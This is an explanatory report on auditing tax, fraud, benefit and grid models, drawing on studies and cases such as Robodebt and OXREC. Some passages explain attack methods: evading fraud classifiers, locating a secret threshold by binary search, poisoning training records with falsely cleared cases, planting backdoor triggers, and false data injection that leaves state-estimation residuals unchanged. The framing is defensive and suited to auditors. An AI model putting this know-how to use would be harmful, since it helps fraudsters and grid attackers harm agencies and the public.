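*FraudBench*, a set of standard tests on four public data sets, shows that the number of successful attacks depends heavily on how the search is designed. Zeng and colleagues attacked a small neural network that predicts defaults on loans from the lender Lending Club. They first ran the attack without enforcing the rules for valid records and discarded impossible records afterward. This left an average of only 3.7 altered records that changed the prediction, so a supplier that used only this method could have reported that the model was almost immune. The average rose to 2,071 when they instead corrected the installment after every step, and to 2,832 when they also kept the attack from changing fields that a borrower cannot edit.

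The attack changed about 2,830 predictions in both of the later versions. The more restricted attacker did better because, without the restriction, about a quarter of the altered records broke some other rule. Changing the borrower's own fields was enough to mislead the model.

On IEEE-CIS, a data set of online payments, the same restriction had the opposite effect and cut valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to which fields hold the useful information. If the model relies on fields that the attacker controls, realistic limits on the attacker give little protection. This supports using third-party data, but only for the fields that drive the score. The counts include predictions that changed in either direction, whereas a real applicant would only try to look safer.

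Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, report milder damage on about 396,000 loans from the same lender. They tested three types of model against four attacks that could alter only details such as stated income, debts and loan purpose. The attacks lowered their main measure, ROC AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random good loan above a random bad one), from about 0.90 to between 0.855 and 0.878. In a preliminary test without the restriction, two of the attacks lowered it to 0.78 and 0.74.

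The two studies do not contradict each other, since they used different measures and let the attacker change different fields. Neither estimated the cost of the false entries. An auditor of a tax model can use their methods but should not expect the same numbers.

Kireev and colleagues used prices to evaluate attacks on fraud models for the IEEE-CIS payments. The attacker could change only the card type, the email domain and the device type. The average successful attack made a profit of roughly $10 to $125, depending on the model. Nearly every attack succeeded against the most vulnerable model. Attacks succeeded far less often against a simple logistic regression, but that model classified only 62 percent of payments correctly.

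### Defenses and what they cost

The surest defense against evasion is to remove every field that the attacker can change. On the same payments data, this reduced accuracy from 75.5 to 68.5 percent. On a set of home-loan applications, where the attacker could change 28 of the 33 fields, accuracy fell from 68.0 to 55.6 percent, not much better than a coin toss. Getting the same facts from employers, banks or registers is usually better because it keeps the information but removes the applicant's control over it.

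Another defense is *adversarial training*, which adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data. *FraudBench* measures its effect by PR-AUC, a score for how well a model ranks bad cases above good ones. The attack on the Lending Club model reduced this score from 0.308 to 0.105, and adversarial training raised it to 0.316. Clipping extreme values, a defense that takes less computation, left it at 0.105.

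Adversarial training can also mislead the people who rely on it. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that training against one attack helped against closely related ones but much less against random corruption of the data. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection. One of their models reached a ROC AUC of 0.98 on attacked applications, compared with 0.906 on ordinary ones. Manipulated applications should not be easier to judge, so the model had probably learned to recognize traces of that attack. In some of Kireev and colleagues' home-loan tests, training that assumed every attacker had the same budget increased the profit of attackers who spent more on more valuable cases. An auditor should therefore test a defended model with at least one attack that its builders did not use in training.

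### Learning from repeated applications

The greedy search needs thousands of queries to the model, and an ordinary taxpayer gets one a year. She also learns little from hearing nothing back, since the tax office examines so few returns. Applicants can learn much more from a benefits website that accepts applications at any hour and answers within a day. In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection*, Miller writes that investigators described criminal networks sending hundreds of scripted applications to government programs and adjusting them after each refusal. The article is an opinion piece and gives no measurements of how well this works.

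If a system flags a claim whenever one declared amount exceeds a secret threshold between $0 and $10,240, an attacker can locate the threshold to within $10 using ten applications, because each result lets the attacker halve the remaining range. Real models combine many fields, so probing them takes many more applications. If the agency allows each person two applications a year, one person needs five years to submit ten, but a ring with five stolen identities needs only one year. A limit on applications therefore works only if the agency also links those that share a bank account, a device or an address.

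To test this, the auditor gives a simulated attacker 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 applications and reports the escape rate for each. The auditor also records how many applications the attacker makes before the agency's monitoring raises an alarm. The agency can make the attack harder by answering more slowly. Random examinations also help, because the attacker can then no longer be sure that a flagged application had a high score.

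### Whether secrecy is enough

Agencies often keep their models secret. There is a reasonable case for this, since people who don't know the weights or the cut-off will waste effort on useless lies, and some won't try to deceive the model at all. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy "is not a robust solution" because information can leak and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions.

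In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when people learn a hidden rule from other people's results. They used 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper and a model designed for applicants who know the rule. They define the *price of opacity* as the model's error rate when applicants respond to their own guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one. It was about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and still about 4 points after each had seen 4,096.

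Much of the harm fell on honest people. The model refused about half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under an open rule, because they had little information and misjudged what they needed to do. People with few contacts to learn from did worst.

This is a strong objection to the view that secrecy does no harm, but it doesn't show that publication is always better. Ghalme and colleagues note that the "price of opacity" can be negative, meaning that secrecy can reduce a classifier's errors. Their model also assumes that applicants will adjust their answers, while a tax office wants most people to report the truth. Secrecy may slow down attackers of a tax office's model, because outcomes arrive late and reveal little. It offers much less protection to a benefits agency that decides thousands of claims a week.

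An auditor can measure how much secrecy protects a model by running the search twice, first with an attacker who knows the model completely and then with one who works from a copy built from, say, 200 observed decisions. If the escape rates are 14 and 6 percent, secrecy lowers the rate by 8 percentage points. That protection may last only until a former employee reveals how the model works, so the acceptance criterion should apply to the 14 percent rate.

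Miller recommends that agencies put less detail about their models into refusal letters. But claimants need reasons to appeal, and the American rules for high-impact AI require remedies or appeals. A letter can state the fact at issue, such as a rent the agency could not confirm, without revealing the model's weight for that fact or its cut-off.

### Wrongly cleared cases that become training data

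A filer can poison the training records without help from a corrupt clerk like the one in the earlier example. If an examiner accepts a convincing false invoice, the case enters the records as "no change". Suppose 200 examined returns claim an unusual expense and 120 of them understate the tax. If examiners accept false invoices for 60 of those 120, the recorded rate of understatement falls from 60 to 30 percent. A model trained on these records gives the expense less weight, so examiners see fewer such returns and everyone who uses the scheme is less likely to be caught.

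The IRS's long-standing scoring formula has some protection against fraudsters who try to plant false cases in its training data. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the IRS trains the formula on research examinations of about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, not on ordinary examinations. Fraudsters cannot choose to be in that sample. If every return had an equal chance of selection, a ring that wanted 100 false cases in the sample would have to file about 0.7 percent of all returns in the country. The IRS samples some groups more heavily than others, so a ring in a heavily sampled group would need to file fewer. Examiners also check research returns almost line by line, so they are more likely to catch a false invoice.

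The newer IRS models that learn from current returns have a different weakness. They treat common patterns as normal, so if thousands of one tax preparer's clients claim the same inflated deduction, it may stop looking unusual even if examiners make no mistakes.

Miller also warns of *backdoors*, in which an attacker plants training cases that teach a model to clear any claim with a particular trigger, such as a certain combination of zip code and filing date. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally on every other claim.

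An auditor can measure the risk by adding false outcomes to a copy of the training data, retraining the model, and finding how many false outcomes it takes to double the escape rate. The cost of the attack is that number times the cost of getting one false case past an examiner. The agency should also have a second examiner recheck a random sample of cleared cases, since the share of mistakes among them shows how easily false outcomes enter the records. Other useful defenses are to cap the number of training cases that come from any one preparer or address, and to require every new model to do at least as well as the last on a fixed set of carefully checked cases.

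### How many cases to examine at random

Random examinations help against both evasion and poisoning. Even a return with a very low score can be examined, and the results show how much fraud falls below the cut-off. But random examinations take staff time and burden honest people. If the invented tax office from the first section makes 100 of its 500 examinations at random, it should expect to find about five understated returns and to examine about 95 honest filers. Five cases are too few to estimate precisely how many people escape detection.

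Henderson and colleagues studied this trade-off with IRS research examinations from 2006 to 2014. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised a lot of revenue but gave badly biased estimates of underpayment in the whole population. Choosing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias. They also designed a method that selects returns at random but gives riskier ones a higher chance, so that analysts can correct for each return's chance of selection. They did not test any of these methods against filers who change their behavior in response.

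Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, start from such behavior. Their "audit" is a check on one person's claim. Each claimant has a true category i and may report any category k, which brings the payment pay(k). The agency announces the probability pₖ that it will check a report of k, and each check costs it a fixed amount. A liar who is checked loses pen(k), which is at least as large as the payment. The expected value of a lie is therefore

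pay(k) − pₖ · pen(k).

The value of a lie does not depend on the liar's true category, so the same lie is best for everyone. People tell it only if its value exceeds the payment they would receive for telling the truth.

In a two-category example, half of the claimants belong in each category. The low category pays 1, the high category pays 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the high one is 4. If the agency checks a share p of high claims, a false claim has an expected value of 2 − 4p, which exceeds the 1 from a truthful low claim when p is below one quarter. Under the example's assumed values for correct and incorrect payments, the agency's net benefit per claimant is 0.24 if it checks 24 percent of high claims and 1.87 if it checks 26 percent, so an agency just below the threshold would benefit greatly from a few more checks.

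The agency always gains slightly by moving closer to the threshold from above, but at the threshold low-category claimants are indifferent and may all lie. There may therefore be no exactly optimal policy. Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm that comes as close to the best result as the agency likes. They also give a method for an agency that does not know how many people belong in each category. The agency learns over repeated rounds, and its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks toward zero. The best policy sometimes allows lies, because checking everyone who might lie would cost more than the lies do.

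With a fixed staff, an agency can check a smaller share of high claims as more people make them. Suppose there are 1,000 claimants in the example and the agency can make 200 checks. If everyone is truthful, 500 people claim the high payment, the agency can check 40 percent of them, and lying is unprofitable. If everyone claims the high payment, the agency can check only 20 percent, and lying is profitable. Either situation can sustain itself. Das and colleagues plan for the worse one and prove that no policy can rule it out with 250 checks or fewer. An auditor should therefore ask how many claims the agency could check during a surge, as well as how many it checks now.

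The model assumes that people know the check rates and respond rationally, and that every check reveals the truth. If checks caught only 60 percent of lies, the agency in the example would have to check about 42 percent of high claims instead of 25 percent. The authors leave imperfect checks to future work, along with designing the scoring model and the checking policy together.

The penalties needed to deter lying may also be unrealistically large. If the tax office examines 1 percent of returns at random, a lie that gains the filer $1,000 stops being profitable only when getting caught costs more than $100,000. Most real penalties are far smaller, so the tax office also needs third-party data that make lying difficult. Such data matter even more against fraud rings that use stolen identities, since the penalty would fall on someone else.

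## Tax and fraud models facing unusual cases, changed conditions and programming errors

Tax and fraud systems can do serious harm even when nobody tries to deceive them. Their designers may assume that people's incomes are steadier than they are. A new law or a recession can change what an honest tax return looks like, and a programmer can mix up two formulas. Auditors looking for these failures need realistic test cases and correct arithmetic more than simulated attacks.

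### Robodebt and irregular incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. Its rule-based software applied fixed arithmetic to government records and did not use machine learning. A machine-learning model with the same inputs could have failed in the same way, and the same tests would have exposed the fault.

The Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that the government set up in 2022. A person's benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The department estimated each fortnight's earnings by *income averaging*, which in the simplest case means dividing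 the annual figure by 26 and assuming the person earned that amount every fortnight.

In an invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in that fortnight. Three people each earn A$15,600 in a year, an average of A$600 a fortnight. Someone who earns A$600 in a fortnight receives a benefit of 500 − 0.5 × (600 − 150) = A$275.

| Person | Actual earnings | Fortnights on benefit | Correct payment | Payment implied by averaging | Result |
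|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | A$600 every fortnight | 26 | A$7,150 | A$7,150 | No debt |
| Student | A$1,560 in each of 10 fortnights, then nothing | The 16 without earnings | A$8,000 | A$4,400 | False debt of A$3,600 |
| Casual worker | A$1,200 every second fortnight | 26 | A$6,500 | A$7,150 | Apparent underpayment of A$650 |

The student claimed nothing while she worked and reported everything correctly, but averaging spreads her wages over the months when she earned nothing. The casual worker gets no benefit in her working fortnights, and averaging makes it wrongly appear that the department owes her money. A tester who tried only people like the shop assistant would miss both errors.

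In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the commission points out that many benefit recipients don't work standard full-time hours. Irregular earnings were therefore common, although the averaging rule treated them as unusual. The rule works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The expert also found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies that Australian governments had developed since the 1980s.

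The scheme ran until November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered part of this sum, more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government settled with the victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020.

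The royal commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commissioner's preface describes income averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

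The Robodebt scheme had already drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. An auditor should therefore ask what share of appealed decisions tribunals overturn, and at what share the agency has promised to stop and investigate.

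The department could have tested averaging directly, at little cost, on 300 past recipients who had a payslip for every fortnight, including 100 students and 100 casual workers. It would have calculated each person's debt twice, once from the payslips and once by averaging. The auditor should report the results for each group separately, because a large group of steady earners would hide the students' errors in an overall average.

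Learned models need a similar test. According to TIGTA, the IRS's model for individual returns computes an expected amount for each completed line and gives a higher risk score to lines that differ more from that amount. An honest return from someone who retired in March or lost a shop to a fire may differ a lot on several lines. The auditor can ask experienced examiners to write a few hundred such returns, then run the model on them and compare the share it flags with the share it flags among ordinary honest returns.

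### New laws, recessions and the population stability index

Distribution shift can make ordinary cases look unusual to a model. Suppose a recession cuts a caterer's receipts from $90,000 to $50,000, while loan payments and insurance keep her vehicle costs at $20,000. Those costs rise from 22 to 40 percent of her receipts. If the model weights this ratio heavily, her risk score rises even though she is as honest as before. A new law that lets businesses deduct the full price of a van in the year they buy it would have a similar effect.

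The consequences of wrong scores depend on how the agency sets its cut-off. A tax office with staff for 500 examinations still examines 500 returns, but it may choose the wrong ones. A benefits agency that flags every score of 0.70 or more could flag twice as many people as before.

Analysts often watch for such changes with the *population stability index* (PSI). They divide the scores, or one input, into bins and compare the share of cases in each bin now with the share when they built the model:

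PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where e is the expected (old) share of a bin, a is the actual (new) share, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all bins. Every term is zero or positive, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. Suppose half of the returns used to score below 50 and half above, and the shares are now 60 and 40 percent. Then

PSI = (0.6 − 0.5) ln(0.6/0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04.

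A common rule of thumb in credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift. These limits are conventions and are unrelated to the harm a shift causes.

Small samples can also raise the index. With ten bins and only 200 new cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/200 = 0.045, even if nothing has changed and the old shares are known exactly. A weekly index for a small office may therefore be mostly noise.

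A model can make many new errors while its population stability index (PSI) stays small. Suppose an agency flags the top 1 percent of its 40,000 claims, and a change in the rules pushes another 1 percent, all from honest claimants, over the cut-off. The agency now sends investigators to 400 more innocent households, but the PSI, calculated with one bin on each side of the cut-off, is only 0.007.

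The PSI can be zero even when the model gets much worse. Suppose a new tax credit leads 3,000 more filers to understate their tax, on returns that look just like honest ones. The distribution of scores stays the same, but the model misses 3,000 more cases. Statisticians often call this kind of change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes *concept drift*. Conversely, if inflation raises every amount by 10 percent, the PSI of the amounts may be large although the ranking of returns hardly changes.

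Auditors can test how a model will handle changed conditions before they occur. When parliament passes a new deduction, they can rewrite 5,000 honest returns from last year as if the deduction had applied and run the model again. If the model flagged 10 of the original returns and flags 40 of the rewritten ones, the agency should change it before the filing season. This test shows how the new rules alone affect the model's results, but it can't predict how many people will abuse the deduction.

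Frequent retraining solves part of the problem. The IRS division for large businesses told TIGTA that it had reduced the risk of drift in its corporate model by always training on the latest tax year's returns. In a recession, such a model would learn that low receipts are normal, but not whether an unusual return is still likely to be wrong, because the returns come without examination results. Retraining also makes it harder to identify which version of a model was used. The IRS reruns its model for individual returns about six times per tax year as more returns arrive, so an auditor needs to record which run produced a score.

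### Outcomes that a tax office never sees

A tax office cannot easily tell whether errors have increased, because it only knows the outcomes of the returns it has examined. Statisticians call this the *selective-labels* problem (a label is a recorded outcome).

The invented tax office had a hit rate of 60 percent (300 of 500 examinations) and missed 4,700 understated returns. If the new credit adds 3,000 understated returns with ordinary scores, the next 500 examinations may again find 300. The hit rate would then stay at 60 percent while missed returns rose to 7,700. Managers who watch only the hit rate and the PSI would not notice the increase.

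The same problem makes it hard to compare two models. Suppose a new model would also choose 500 returns, of which the office has already examined 200 because the old model chose them too. Examiners found understated tax in 130 of those 200. The other 300 have not been examined, so the new model's hit rate could be anywhere from 26 percent (130/500) to 86 percent (430/500). A supplier might quote 65 percent (130/200) and call the new model better, but that figure covers only returns that both models chose.

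Examining some of the missing cases narrows the range. If the office examines 100 of the 300 at random and finds 55 understated, it can estimate 165 for the whole group and a hit rate of (130 + 165)/500 = 59 percent. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so the office still couldn't say which model is better, but it would know that the new model is not dramatically worse. Random examinations from the whole population would show how much both models miss, and they also deter manipulation.

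TIGTA reports that before the IRS deployed the model that recommends issues on individual returns, it compared the model with manual classification in a controlled trial. The IRS tested its corporate model only against past examination results. Those results came from returns selected by earlier methods, so they provide little evidence about returns that only the new model would choose.

### Using examination results to correct the models

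TIGTA's report of May 19, 2025 criticized the IRS for making too little use of the outcomes it has. The IRS lacked a sufficient process for determining whether its deployed models outperformed earlier methods. The large-business division had no specific data on examinations that came from its corporate model, and the first large-partnership examinations had not closed. The IRS ran pilots and back-tests before deployment but did not continue them afterward.

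TIGTA suggested four comparisons for the model that recommends issues on individual returns:

- whether examinations of the recommended issues led to changes in tax
- whether issues that examiners added themselves did so more often
- where the model and the examiners disagreed, and why
- how the productive issues changed from one tax year to the next.

Examiners' additions are especially useful because they provide outcomes for issues that the model overlooked, but they do not solve the selective-labels problem. Returns reach this model only after the IRS's older scoring formula has ranked them highly, so the results describe mistakes only on high-scoring returns. If the IRS stopped recommending an issue because it rarely produced changes in this group, it could miss the same issue on other returns.

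Timing also limits how much examination results can improve the model. For tax year 2021, the first examinations began in October 2022 and the model last ran in February 2023, so only examinations that opened and closed between those dates could have influenced the last run. Results can still improve later years' models, unless the law has changed. TIGTA cites GAO guidance that agencies should decide and document how much drift is acceptable and re-evaluate models after major tax law changes.

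The IRS agreed to add examination results to its monitoring and to draw up a measurement plan, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. TIGTA's entry on Oversight.gov lists the recommendations as open. Staffing is a constraint. The IRS research unit that helped build these models told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time.

The disagreement is also older than the AI models. In *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level Could* (2019), TIGTA argued that examination results should be used to improve the older scoring formula. The IRS replied that it could not act on the specific results in the report. The IRS had a point, since ordinary examinations are a biased sample and the formula already had its own research examinations. But the newer models don't learn from any examination results, so there is now a stronger case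 for checking them against the results of ordinary examinations.

### A Dutch risk score with swapped formulas

Monitoring can also reveal programming errors, but they may go unnoticed for years if nobody checks the calculation. OXREC, a tool that the Dutch probation service used to estimate the risk of reoffending, ran with such errors from 2018. It works much like a tax or fraud model, combining 13 facts about a person into a score and sorting the score into low, medium or high risk. The probation service used it about 43,500 times a year in advice to prosecutors and courts.

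*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, found three faults in the probation service's software:

- The formulas for detained and non-detained people were the wrong way round, which made the estimates too low for detained people and too high for others.
- The software treated people detained for less than six months as non-detained.
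- The weight for drug problems in the formula for general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The first two faults happened to cancel out for people with short detentions. The software wrongly classed them as non-detained but then applied the formula for detained people, which was the right one. Correcting only the swapped formulas would have made this group's correct results wrong. Testers therefore need to rerun every case after any repair, including those that were right before.

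The wrong drug weight had a smaller effect. OXREC comes from a *proportional hazards* model, in which a weight w multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w. The correct multiplier is e^0.571 ≈ 1.77, but the software used e^0.512 ≈ 1.67. If someone without drug problems has a 30 percent risk, an otherwise identical person with drug problems should have a risk of 1 − 0.7^1.77 ≈ 47 percent, leaving aside later Dutch adjustments. The software would give about 45 percent. Both count as medium risk, which runs from 30 to 50 percent, so checking only the categories would not reveal the error.

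OXREC was also affected by distribution shift. Its developers at the University of Oxford had fitted the weights to 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch applied it to suspects and to convicted people outside prison as well. In a test on 15,401 Dutch cases, the tool's ROC AUC for ranking reoffenders above others was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. It also greatly overestimated the risk of reoffending, so the developers scaled down everyone's estimate by the same factor, which corrected the average but could not improve the ranking.

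The Dutch version also defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently from the Swedish one. In Sweden, "employed" meant having at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after children. It left out severe mental illness because data were lacking, and calculated every risk as if nobody had it.

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors calculated the risk for all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, once correctly and once as the probation service did.

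| Result | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are percentages of combinations, and some combinations describe many more real people than others. The inspectors' estimate that OXREC would have given a different category in about 21 percent of cases is therefore rough. Running both calculations on one year's actual cases would give a better figure. The inspectors also did not investigate how the errors affected the advice or the courts' decisions.

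Probation officers could overrule OXREC, but their final judgment matched its category in 78 percent of cases. This alone doesn't prove that they deferred to it, since good officers should often agree with a good tool. But they had little chance of spotting the errors, because their training didn't explain well enough how the tool worked.

DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the service has stopped using the systems. The service's director could not rule out that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. The article says that the formulas for "people with convictions and suspects" had been swapped. This is not quite right, because convicted people outside prison belong to the non-detained group.

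The probation service had concluded that OXREC was not an AI system, while the inspectorate considers it high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses the case to explore where classical statistics ends and AI begins. The classification affects which legal duties apply, but not how much harm a swapped formula does.

### Recalculating from the written rule

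The inspectors found the errors by reading the code and its design documents, and measured their size by recalculating the results from the published studies. Recalculation is the most direct test for a programming error. Someone who has not seen the agency's code writes a second version from the published rule, runs both on the same cases, and investigates every difference.

A few hand-worked examples would probably have been enough to reveal the fault in 2018, because OXREC's risk estimates were never exactly right. The tester should compare the percentages before they are rounded or sorted into categories, because two different percentages can fall into the same category, as in the drug weight example. Choosing cases on each side of every boundary in the rule, such as detentions of five and seven months, also helps.

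The tester can recalculate the steps around a learned model that follow written rules, such as how the software calculates the caterer's vehicle-cost ratio, what it enters for a blank line, and which score triggers a flag. No written rule gives the right answer for each person, but a second copy of the model should give the same score as the live system for the same inputs.

Recalculating a system's results won't reveal a mistake in the rule the tester starts from. Robodebt's software may have divided annual income by 26 correctly, and a second program written from the same specification would have produced the same results. The tester would have found the fault only by starting from the law on fortnightly income.

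### Metamorphic testing of tax software

Working out the right answer sometimes takes hours of legal work, which makes a model's output hard to check. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*. *Metamorphic testing* avoids it by changing an input in a way that should have a known effect and checking whether the output changes as expected. For example, a tester may not know how much tax a couple owes, but can be sure that the amount should not rise if one of them turns 65 and nothing else changes.

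Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, applied this idea to OpenTaxSolver, a free program that calculates US income tax. US tax courts hold taxpayers responsible for errors in such programs. The researchers worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 relations on disability, itemized deductions, and credits for low earners, children and education. One concerns medical expenses, which are deductible only above 7.5 percent of income. On an income of $60,000 the threshold is $4,500, so raising the expenses from zero to $3,000 must not change the tax.

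Their tool starts from an invented taxpayer, makes random changes that the relation allows, and compares the two results. When it finds a violation, it searches near the worst one so far. In 15 minutes it typically produced tens of thousands of tests for each relation on the earned income tax credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers.

The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver failed every test of the credit's income limit for married couples who file jointly. It did not check the limit, so couples could claim and receive money they were not entitled to. It also failed most tests of the rule that excluded married people who file separately. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed both sets of tests, so passing one year did not ensure that the next year's version would be correct. In 2021 Congress made separate filers eligible, so omitting the check that excluded them became correct without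 any change to the code.

The researchers also found violations when the calculated refund was close to zero and in rare cases where users could choose an option. They trained decision trees, which sort cases by yes-or-no questions, to show programmers when the software failed.

When no test fails, the tool uses a statistical rule to decide when to stop. To conclude with strong evidence that at least a share θ of the possible changes would pass, it needs K passes in a row, where

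K ≥ −log B / log θ.

B measures the strength of the evidence, and the researchers set it to 100. For θ = 0.95, this gives K = 90 tests, which is a fairly weak guarantee for software with many users. If a fault affects one in 1,000 of the random changes, 90 tests have about a 91 percent chance (0.999^90) of missing it. Because the changes are random, they may also rarely produce situations that are common among real taxpayers.

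A relation can also be too weak to catch a serious fault. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, give the example of a program that charges a flat 12 percent. US law taxed a single person's first $11,600 at 10 percent and the next part at 12 percent, so someone with $20,000 of taxable income owed $2,168. The faulty program charges $2,400 but still satisfies the relation that higher income must never mean lower tax.

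The researchers therefore propose *higher-order* relations, which compare how fast the tax rises at different incomes, but the choice of incomes matters. The flat tax would pass their printed formula, which compares two rates of increase within the 12 percent bracket, because both rates are 12 percent. It fails their "threshold jump" test, which compares the rates on either side of a boundary. The tax should rise by $200 between $9,600 and $11,600 and by $240 between $11,600 and $13,600, but the flat tax rises by $240 both times.

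Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues built these tests into a system of AI agents that turns tax publications into code. Using the small language model GPT-4o-mini, the system had a worst-case pass rate of 45 percent on complex tasks, compared with 9 to 15 percent for the larger models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on their own. Those models are well out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current AI can do. The tests work equally well on code from newer models or from people.

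*Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar system for the yearly updates, in which code counts as correct if it passes every metamorphic test. The flat-tax example shows why an auditor should not accept that standard. If the relation being tested is right, a failed test proves that something is wrong, but passing every test proves only that the software has none of the faults the tests can detect.

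The safest relations to test in a learned risk score are changes that should have no effect, such as listing a taxpayer's children in a different order. It is less common to know whether a change should raise or lower the score, but for OXREC one such test would have revealed the swap. For otherwise identical answers, the formula for detained people should give a higher risk than the other formula, but in the probation service's software it gave a lower one.

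Metamorphic testing would have exposed Robodebt's error too. Suppose the student in the earlier example earns another A$2,600 during the fortnights when she claims nothing. Her entitlement in the other 16 fortnights can't change. But averaging adds A$100 to her apparent income in every fortnight, which reduces her calculated benefit by A$50 each time and increases her false debt by 16 × A$50 = A$800. A tester could have found this error without knowing how much benefit she was owed.

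## Electricity: false measurements, rare grid states and unsafe switching

### What AI does in control rooms

Most of the AI in grid control rooms gives advice, and operators decide whether to follow it. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses a tool called GridOptions that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines, including switching. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written at TenneT, describes the exchange as one-directional, with the tool supplying context and recommendations and the operator making the decision. The California Independent System Operator has been piloting a language-model assistant that looks for anomalies in requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Its suggestions remain advisory, according to *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan).

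Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, uses an AI tool called Optimizer to activate control energy without waiting for approval. Control energy is power that the operator calls on at short notice to keep generation and consumption in balance. Optimizer predicts how much the grid will need, then picks and activates the cheapest offers. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the tool began as a decision aid that staff hardly used, and that it went into automatic operation between January and May 2025. Operators still check its results regularly, so an auditor would want to know how much damage a bad decision could do between two checks.

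Tools that propose switching actions are spreading but still immature. NESO, which operates Great Britain's grid, found such tools partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. ENTSO-E (2025), the European association of transmission operators, has asked the EU for AI safety standards that cover auditability, for clear liability rules, and for mechanisms to ensure that AI supports operators without replacing their oversight.

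### How operators estimate the state of the grid

All of these tools depend on *state estimation*, the best-fit calculation that turns imperfect meter readings into a picture of the whole grid. In the simplest version, the readings z and the unknown state x satisfy

z = Hx + e,

where e is the meter error and the matrix H describes how the lines connect and how easily power flows along each of them.

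In an invented grid with three nodes, called *buses*, one bus is the reference, and x₁ and x₂ are the voltage angles at the other two, buses 1 and 2. A bus's voltage angle is how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of the voltage at the reference. Power flows along a line in proportion to the difference between the angles at its ends. Three meters measure the flows from bus 1 to the reference, from bus 2 to the reference, and from bus 1 to bus 2. If the lines are identical and the units suitably chosen, H has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1).

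The least-squares estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. If all three meters are equally accurate, this reduces to x̂₁ = (2z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/3 and x̂₂ = (z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃)/3.

Suppose the readings are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.23, where 1 stands for 1,000 megawatts (MW). They are slightly inconsistent, because the third should equal the first minus the second, or 0.20. The estimate is x̂ = (0.31, 0.09), which implies flows of 0.31, 0.09 and 0.22. The *residual*, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the readings and these implied flows. Here it is (−0.01, 0.01, 0.01), with a length of about 0.017.

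The control center raises an alarm if the length of the residual exceeds a threshold, say 0.03. If the first meter breaks and reads 0.40, the length rises to 0.040, which triggers the alarm. This check works well for detecting a single broken meter.

### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

An attacker who changes several readings consistently can avoid the alarm. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, an extended version of a 2009 conference paper, proved that any added error of the form a = Hc passes the check if the original readings passed it. The attacker can choose any c. Because the least-squares formula is linear, the new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

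(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old residual.

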